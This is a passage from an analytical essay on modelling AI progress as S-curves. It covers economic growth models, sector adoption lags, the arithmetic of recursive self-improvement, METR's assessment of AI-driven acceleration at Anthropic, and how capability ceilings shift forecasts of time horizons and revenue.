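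If the complexity of tasks has a maximum, full automation arrives on a definite date, which Korinek and Suh place either five or 20 years away. Growth then settles at 18% a year rather than becoming infinite, because people still have to save and build the machines. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start rising again after about nine years, once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce.

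Korinek and Suh also consider inputs in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If production depends on such an input and technology doesn't otherwise improve, the economy's total output eventually stagnates, even if no sector has reached its own ceiling.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links automation directly to effective compute. Machines start taking over more tasks when the largest AI systems pass a certain level of training compute, and the automated share then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. The "FLOP gap" is the increase in compute from start to finish, measured in powers of ten. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, a gap of four powers of ten would take 3.6 years and a gap of eight 7.2 years. In the five-sector example, a small gap corresponds to sectors that rise almost together.

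GATE projects very fast growth even though its tasks are complements. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70%. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical episode of the economists' podcast Empiricrafting, highlights the model's default projection that world output will grow 23% in 2027. Nothing in the economic data from 2026 suggests that growth is about to reach that rate.

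Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE underestimates growth in one respect, because it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI. But *Announcing GATE* also points out an error that makes growth too fast: the model lets software replace human labour in every task, when in practice many tasks would need robots or other equipment. In an optional part of GATE that is especially relevant to S-curves, investors consider several possible automation paths, all but one of which flatten before full automation. The paths are identical until they flatten, so investors can rule one out only when automation passes its ceiling. Until then, the uncertainty can reduce or delay investment.

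### Weak links and infinite productivity

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build the strongest case for slow acceleration, in a draft whose numbers they describe as preliminary. They set σ at 0.3 and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest stayed the same. If s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks, output is multiplied by

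(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, on the assumption that half of all pay goes to it. The formula gives these gains in output:

| Elasticity of substitution | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. That would be a large gain for a normal decade but is very small given infinite productivity. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple. The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ. Even good estimates of σ from past decades may not apply to an economy in which AI can reorganise production around the tasks it does well.

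The formula also helps explain why GATE is more optimistic. GATE's default corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. At that value, infinite productivity in 30% of tasks raises output by 73%, compared with 17% when σ is 0.3. A 73% gain spread over three years would be 20% growth a year, before counting any further gains from workers moving to other tasks or from extra investment.

Jones and Tonetti base their projections on past automation. For each sector, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate which ones machines could do in each decade. By this measure, machines do about 50% of the tasks in retail and more than 85% in computers and electronics. Across the US private business sector, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

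They then calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. That growth therefore came mostly from automating more tasks. Better machines alone would have done little, because output would still have depended on people, who improve slowly, for two thirds of tasks.

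ChatGPT's estimates are a weak basis for such precise numbers. Jones and Tonetti report that if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The dates in their projections depend on these estimates, though their argument about weak links does not.

If AI continues the historical pattern, growth is projected to rise from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth is projected to pass 6% by 2030, approach 10% by 2040 and become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

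Jones and Tonetti also model three end points for each of these two cases: machines eventually do every task, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep about 3% of tasks forever. In the slower case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A permanent weak link limits the gains from automation, but economists could not detect the limit in economic data until the economy was close to it.

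### AI use by firms and sectors

To apply any of these models, a forecaster needs to know how far apart the sectors' S-curves are. Surveys of AI use give a rough idea. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In early 2024, about 5% had (Bonney et al., 2024). The share ranged from about 18% in the information sector to under 2% in construction and agriculture.

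AI use has grown since, but we can use these figures to illustrate how to estimate the lag between sectors. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the odds of adoption grow exponentially. The odds in the information sector were about 16 times those in construction, which is four doublings. If the odds doubled every year in both sectors, construction would be four years behind, and if they doubled every three years, it would be 12 years behind. This estimate assumes that adoption has the same pace and ceiling in both sectors, and the survey can't confirm either assumption. The survey also counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as one that has automated half its work.

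*Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, compared how advanced AI was in four sectors. It found that AI capabilities were mostly low in health care, finance, and climate and energy, though some finance systems, such as those for trading and customer service, were starting to show more advanced capabilities. Transport had made some progress towards systems that operate on their own for long periods.

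Finance and transport may be slightly ahead, but all four sectors were near the bottom of RAND's scale in September 2025. S-curves with different speeds look similar near the start, so the sectors could still rise together or decades apart. A comparison from a single date can't show how fast any of them is rising.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) gives each of 22 industries its own ceiling for AI. The ceiling is 10.39 for investment banking and 4.26 for construction, based on factors such as how repetitive the work is and how strictly it is regulated. In the model, firms move towards their industry's ceiling in three successive logistic waves. But Barr assumed these S-curves instead of finding them in data on output. For example, he made the third wave 30% less steep than the second because AI agents still had little autonomy in practice. He also scored some of the inputs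 himself, and says nobody has yet established whether other raters would agree.

Barr compared ten firms' scores for 2021 with how their profit margins changed up to 2023 and found a rank correlation of 0.82. Such a small sample gives little support to the index, and the comparison gives none to the shape of the curves. His ceilings may be useful guesses for an investor comparing industries, but they aren't evidence that AI will level off in construction at less than half its level in banking.

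### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economists can also look for takeoff in the total. In 2021 William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, meaning that progress in computing and AI crosses some boundary beyond which economic growth keeps accelerating. He proposed six signs:

- capital can easily replace labour
- productivity growth is rising
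- capital receives a rising share of income
- capital is growing faster than output
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital
- more productivity growth is missing from the official accounts

He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, which follows up Nordhaus's work with 12 indicators. It went online in June 2026 with a wider set of data on AI and the economy, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced. At around that time, the indicators stood as follows:

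| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity and in labour productivity; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

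The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff, and even the two indicators it rated as strong evidence are weaker than that rating suggests. For each indicator, the lab fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulated what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. Values at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations count as strong evidence. An indicator that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore get the top rating. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing long upward trends, so they are consistent with takeoff but show no recent break.

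Productivity is more contested. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double its average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He believes firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. The Tracker, however, rates labour productivity growth as neutral because it shows no break from recent levels. One good year can't settle the disagreement, because productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from year to year.

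In an economy of weak links, economists should also expect neutral results for a long time. After two of the five sectors have each improved tenfold, the harmonic mean has risen by only 56%, or 2.2% a year if spread over 20 years. The Tracker's ratings could therefore stay neutral through the early stages of a very large transformation, so they are better evidence against a takeoff already under way than against a later one.

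Nordhaus's first sign would be the most useful here, because it concerns σ. If capital could replace labour easily enough, weak links would matter much less. The lab leaves this sign out because economists struggle to produce timely, consistent estimates of σ.

### If AI could do every job

The weak-link argument assumes that some essential work stays slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. But he also takes seriously the possibility that AI could do all cognitive tasks more cheaply than people, and that AI with advanced robots could do the same for all physical tasks. No human weak links would then remain. In the five-sector example, all sectors would rise at once and output would jump tenfold under every aggregator.

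Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), puts Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% growth in 2040, somewhat higher than in their March draft, but expects at least 30% by then because of earlier automation. Both sides can accept the same formula for combining tasks into total output and still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the last few tasks, which on the weak-link view are worth more than all the earlier ones.

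The usual reply is that an AI able to do any job would not immediately do every job, because physical work needs machines that somebody has to build. Going from 1% of the robots the world needs to 100% would take 6.6 years if the number doubled every year, and 20 years if it doubled every three. Factories, power stations and mines would have to grow as well. Korinek and Suh's result of 18% growth after full automation reflects the same constraint, since even an economy without weak links can grow only as fast as it builds capital.

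Institutions cause delays too. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, lists the costs of checking AI's work, assuring its quality, accepting liability and fitting it into existing systems. It assumes that AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and that firms automate 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. If spending is spread evenly over tasks, even infinite productivity in that 48% would multiply output by only 1.9 with σ at 0.5, and by 1.3 with σ at 0.3. Under these assumptions, incomplete adoption can limit the gains from AI even when AI keeps improving.

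Some limits could be permanent. Korinek and Suh suggest that people may want judges and priests to remain human even if machines could do the work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people kept 5% of tasks forever, infinite productivity in the rest would raise output 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people become more productive. But not every human job would hold back production as a shortage of electricity would. A factory could expand a great deal without any more priests or professional athletes.

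These delays would slow growth far more if they lasted decades rather than years. In the five-sector example, two-year delays between sectors only reduce peak growth from 26% to about 20%, which would still be unprecedented. Delays of 20 years reduce it to 5% if outputs multiply. Barr notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, could take 20 to 30 years to raise measured productivity. AI may spread faster in office work, where firms already have the computers and the data. Construction and nursing still need machines that can handle unpredictable physical surroundings, and regulators and customers would then need time to trust those machines.

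## AI research as the sector that speeds up the others

The five-sector example assumes that progress in one sector doesn't change the pace of the others. That assumption fails for AI research, because every other sector can use the models it produces. Suppose the sectors start to rise 20 years apart, so the fifth starts 80 years after the first. If the first is AI research and it doubles the pace of everything that follows, the fifth starts after 40 years. AI research can also raise the level at which progress in other sectors flattens out. A care robot that needs thousands of demonstrations for every task might level off far below a nurse's skill, and a better learning method could raise that limit.

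AI research's own output is too small to matter much. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinitely productive software raises US output by only 2% if σ is 0.5. But that calculation leaves out the effect of better software on the growth of other sectors, including AI research itself.

### From better models to better models

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute, and the models help researchers find the next algorithms. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, because researchers usually find the easy ones first.

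A simple model shows which effect wins. Let E be software efficiency, another name for algorithmic efficiency, and let Q be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

E ∝ Q^b

The exponent b is the return to research. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^b. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort per year is proportional to E. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

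E^(1 − 1/b)

If b is above 1, this rises with E, and every gain speeds up the next one. If b is below 1, every gain slows the next one down. So with research fully automated, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The next table shows what happens on either side of the threshold if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

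| | b = 0.9 | b = 1 | b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain per doubling of effort | 1.87-fold | 2-fold | 2.14-fold |
| Time for each new doubling of efficiency | 8% longer | unchanged | 6% shorter |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 35 months | 30 months | 27 months |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 7.2 years | 5 years | 3.8 years |
| Time to a million-fold gain | 23 years | 10 years | 5.9 years |
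| Time to an infinite gain | never | never | 8.2 years |

The columns end up far apart, but after more than two years and a 32-fold gain they differ by only eight months, so an observer could easily miss the moment when a loop became self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another model, in which a system can start to amplify its own progress before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification.

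*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but the data leave a lot of room for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues estimate b by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives b = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the threshold. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year for large pretraining runs to tenfold a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, b could be between 0.8 and 2.1.

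### When people still do part of the work

The loop is weaker while research still depends on people. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by s%. Under full automation s is 1, and the strength of the loop, G = b·s, equals b. If s is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises effort by 41%, and b would have to exceed 2 for the loop to sustain itself.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal, as long as companies keep adding people and chips. Each unit of progress from those inputs leads to G more units through the loop, which lead to G² more, and so on. The total is

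1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G)

A strength of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast as it would be without the loop. At 0.5, progress is twice as fast, at 0.75 four times, and at 0.9 ten times. The last steps towards full automation could therefore matter much more than the early ones. In a related criticism, METR (2026) said Anthropic's February risk report had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

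A one-time boost to research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose research effort triples every year, b is 1, and a new AI tool suddenly doubles research effort. The pace of software progress doubles at first, but it is only 20% faster than it would have been after one year and 6% faster after two, because the extra effort has used up some of the easier ideas. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI has to keep becoming more useful to researchers.

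### Compute for experiments

Even if AI research were fully automated, the supply of chips might still limit it, because the AIs doing the research would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

Suppose that a third of research spending goes on researchers and the rest on experiments, in line with an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. Under the formula for weak links, an infinite supply of AI researchers with no extra chips would then make research only 1.5 times as fast if σ is 0.5, and 3.4 times as fast if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1, there is no limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate σ for AI research was inconclusive.

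Eth and Davidson consider both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. If every turn of the loop needed a new three-month training run, there could be only four turns a year. They reply that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so neither holds back the other.

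That reply assumes researchers can keep shrinking their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If a new method shows its value only in a huge run, researchers have to pay for a huge run to test it. In an extreme case,

capability = min(E, T)·T

where T is training compute. Once E is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips. On the other hand, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs precisely because companies were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

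### Where a self-sustaining loop ends

The infinite gain in the table can't happen, because any given task requires some minimum amount of compute. If K is the highest possible software efficiency, Verhulst's bracket turns the runaway curve into an S-curve:

dE/dt ∝ E^(2 − 1/b)·(1 − E/K)

With b above 1, growth is superexponential at first, then slows, and finally stops at the ceiling. The next table shows how much faster efficiency grows at its peak than at the start:

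| Return to research | Ceiling 1,000 times the starting efficiency | Ceiling a million times the starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1.1 | 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 times as fast |
| b = 1.2 | 2.0 times as fast | 6.2 times as fast |

A more distant ceiling allows a larger total gain and gives the loop more time to accelerate. The proportional growth rate peaks well before halfway to the ceiling, at a twelfth of the way if b is 1.1 and a seventh if b is 1.2. The proportional growth rate in a software-driven acceleration could therefore already be falling while most of the absolute gain was still to come.

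*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds a fuller model from the distance to the limits, the return to research and the initial speed-up from automation. If automation initially tripled the pace of progress, for example, the peaks in the table would be about 4 to 19 times the pace before automation. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These years of progress are measured at the recent pace from software and compute together, although the explosion would come from software alone.

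These probabilities are informed guesses. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers. Their estimate of the distance to the limits is especially speculative, because they got it by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. To show what a million-fold gain might mean, they cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that it could allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, an AI workforce of 30,000 top experts would become one of 30 million, with abilities well beyond any human expert's.

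Individual parts of the software can reach their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If kernels already use 50% of a chip's capacity, their efficiency can at most double. AI may also improve only one of two necessary processes. If both use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop passes its threshold for a while and then falls back below it.

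### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how the loop works in practice comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

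METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae says the figures differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

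Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. At the low end, there is hardly any acceleration. The 1.4 may partly reflect an unusually slow start at Anthropic, since METR names a low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it could be overstating the change. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

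METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the factor of 1.9. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

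According to the figures in Cunningham and colleagues, software efficiency normally triples each year and training compute grows about 4.5-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The ECI rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow 13.5^1.9, or about 140-fold, a year. If software alone produced the acceleration, training compute would still grow 4.5-fold, so software efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold a year instead of threefold. Even if the index rose only 1.4 times as fast, software efficiency would have to improve 8.5-fold a year.

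METR had thought such a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and dependence on compute, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Its researchers changed their minds after seeing the data, so it is less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. They also saw Anthropic's figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, which could help determine whether software had really improved this much.

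The public can't make the same check because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers also have to trust METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was in sight. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access to their models.

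### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In a paper published in September, Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues tried to measure how close the loop is to the threshold. They set b at 1 and estimated that a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm) adds about 6.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

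Their estimate of the actual rise is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and ln 4 / 16 is 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true rise is probably below 9%. The next table applies their formula to other possible gains in research effort over the same 16 points:

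| Gain in research effort | Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 1.1 times |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12-fold | 1.01 | self-sustaining |

Most evidence about the size of this gain comes from Anthropic's staff or code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) infers from the same figure that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

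In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Even if accurate, that would not put the loop over the threshold, because the required gain rises with a model's distance above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the internal model is presumably more than 16 points above it. At 26 points, for example, the required gain would be 55-fold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

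The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on b. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while research effort tripled, b is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a rise of 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to increase as models improve. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Their result is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining up to mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about 2027.

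### Naam's case from real research tasks

Naam, who is more sceptical, argued in a September 2026 guest essay on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check every answer, such as formal mathematics.

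Much of his evidence concerns how little research AI can do alone. Inside OpenAI, models succeeded without human intervention on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July's results were similar to the average. At Anthropic, models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, but completed none fully autonomously.

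In his November essay, Naam compares such figures with extrapolations from benchmarks. For the best model available on 1 September, the ECI implies a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also gives ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with estimates for those same models.

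Naam responds to three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, since converting it into hours relies on a rule of thumb. But METR's direct estimate for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success was three hours, still 12 times the 15 minutes at OpenAI, so changing the measure would shrink the gap but not close it.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic has not published comparable data, but METR's findings give the objection only limited support. According to KSL, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

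The objection that some real tasks are impossible is stronger. Suppose that 14% of tasks can't be done, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work. A model would then need to succeed on 93% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, but on only 58% to reach 50%. Impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, so some of the gap that Naam describes may come from using an 80% threshold. Impossible tasks don't easily explain why the gap is growing, though. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, but a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by about the same factor in both months.

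### How the findings fit together

METR's result is consistent with that of Cunningham and colleagues. METR estimated how much faster progress has become, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether it would keep accelerating without more people or chips. A loop with a strength of 0.47 makes progress 1.9 times as fast but is still less than halfway to the threshold. If AI explains only 80% of the acceleration, a strength of 0.38 is enough. Both figures are below the 0.56 that a fourfold gain in research effort implies. The match is rough, because the formula assumes a steady pace and METR had only about a year of data since the change.

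Naam's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's. If he defines strength in the same way, a loop that has to become 5 to 10 times stronger has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and speeds up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR's main estimate implies a speedup of about 60%. But if the acceleration is only 1.4-fold, as it was when METR included other developers, and AI again explains 80% of it, the speedup is about 30% and the disagreement nearly disappears. Much of the disagreement depends on whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better estimate of the acceleration, and the evidence that might settle this is largely secret.

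The short time horizons on real research tasks don't settle the question either, because they measure how long AI can work without help. A model that needs checking every 15 minutes can still save a researcher hours a day. But the short horizons are good evidence that research is far from full automation. Because b may be above 1, a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become self-sustaining once models no longer need help.

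A faster loop also might not speed up every other sector. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow ones. They consider self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term, especially in software and mathematics, where computers can check the results. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks. AI research could therefore pass the threshold while nursing and construction continued at their old pace, unless it produced methods that let models learn from much less data or from work that is hard to score.

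## What a plateau or an acceleration does to forecasts

A forecast depends more on the level at which AI progress flattens than on whether it flattens. Every S-curve has a ceiling, but the ceiling changes the date of an event only if it is near or below the capability the event requires.

### Ceilings and thresholds

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, and that it starts out doubling every four months. If D is the doubling time, N₀ the current level and T the threshold, exponential growth takes

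D·log₂(T/N₀) = 4 × log₂(167/12) ≈ 15 months

A logistic with the same early doubling time and a ceiling K takes longer by

D·log₂((K − N₀)/(K − T))

| Ceiling | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 1,000 hours | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 500 hours | 17 months | July 2027 |
| 200 hours | 25 months | March 2028 |
| 170 hours | 38 months | April 2029 |
| 100 hours | never | never |

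A ceiling six times as high as the threshold delays the date the threshold is reached by one month. Even a ceiling twice as high delays it by less than one doubling time. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential can therefore agree on this date to within a few months, unless one of them thinks the ceiling is close.

The doubling time matters more than most of these ceilings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would take 27 months to reach 167 hours even with no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to errors that scale every horizon by the same factor. In this example, halving the starting horizon adds four months, while doubling the doubling time adds 15 months.

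The same rule applies to revenue. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd puts frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion a year, growing more than threefold annually. He guesses that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. At threefold growth, revenue would reach that level in 4.2 years. If growth instead slowed toward a ceiling of roughly $25 trillion, the total of white-collar wages, revenue would pass $10 trillion less than six months later than that. But Todd warns that automation could make white-collar work so cheap that AI earns $10 trillion or less even after replacing all of it. Revenue might then never reach the threshold, even though AI could do the work.

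### Which time horizon is enough?

Forecasters disagree on how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace a given kind of worker. Todd thinks a model that can do month-long tasks on METR's suite may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has used a much higher threshold for its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

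At his estimate of four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, so part of that shift came from the threshold rather than a steeper curve.

By August the group was less sure that the method worked at all. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Kwa and colleagues describe AGI as having an infinite horizon, meaning it could complete tasks of any length. An exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon. But if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029. That superexponential curve passes 167 hours, or one work-month, only two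 months before the plain exponential does. The choice of curve therefore hardly affects forecasts of when AI reaches a work-month horizon, but it determines whether the horizon ever becomes infinite.

The kind of task matters too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite, but only a half to a third as long on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. If those ratios applied to a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, its horizon would be about 240 hours, more than a work-month, on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on a company's internal work.

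### Learning from a flat year

A year without AI progress might be only weak evidence of a lasting plateau. Suppose that all the existing components have run out and that new ones arrive at random, one every two years on average. The chance of a year without a new one is then e^(−1/2), or 61%, so a flat year would be ordinary even with plenty of progress still to come.

Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to a lasting plateau beforehand. After t flat years, Bayes' rule raises it to

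p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−t/2))

The next table starts from p = 20%. It also shows what happens if new components arrive only once a decade on average.

| Flat years | One component every 2 years | One component every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% |
| 4 | 65% | 27% |
| 8 | 93% | 36% |

Todd thinks a new driver of AI progress has recently arrived every one or two years, while more fundamental advances, such as deep learning, have come about once a decade. Four flat years would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a lasting plateau if the next step needs only an advance on the scale of reasoning training, but would barely change the odds if it needs one on the scale of deep learning. The second case still counts against transformative AI arriving soon, because a ten-year wait and a permanent plateau imply the same forecast for the next five years.

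The calculation also assumes that a flat chart means flat capability. If the tests were so saturated that they missed half of all new components, one flat year would raise the 20% to only 24%.

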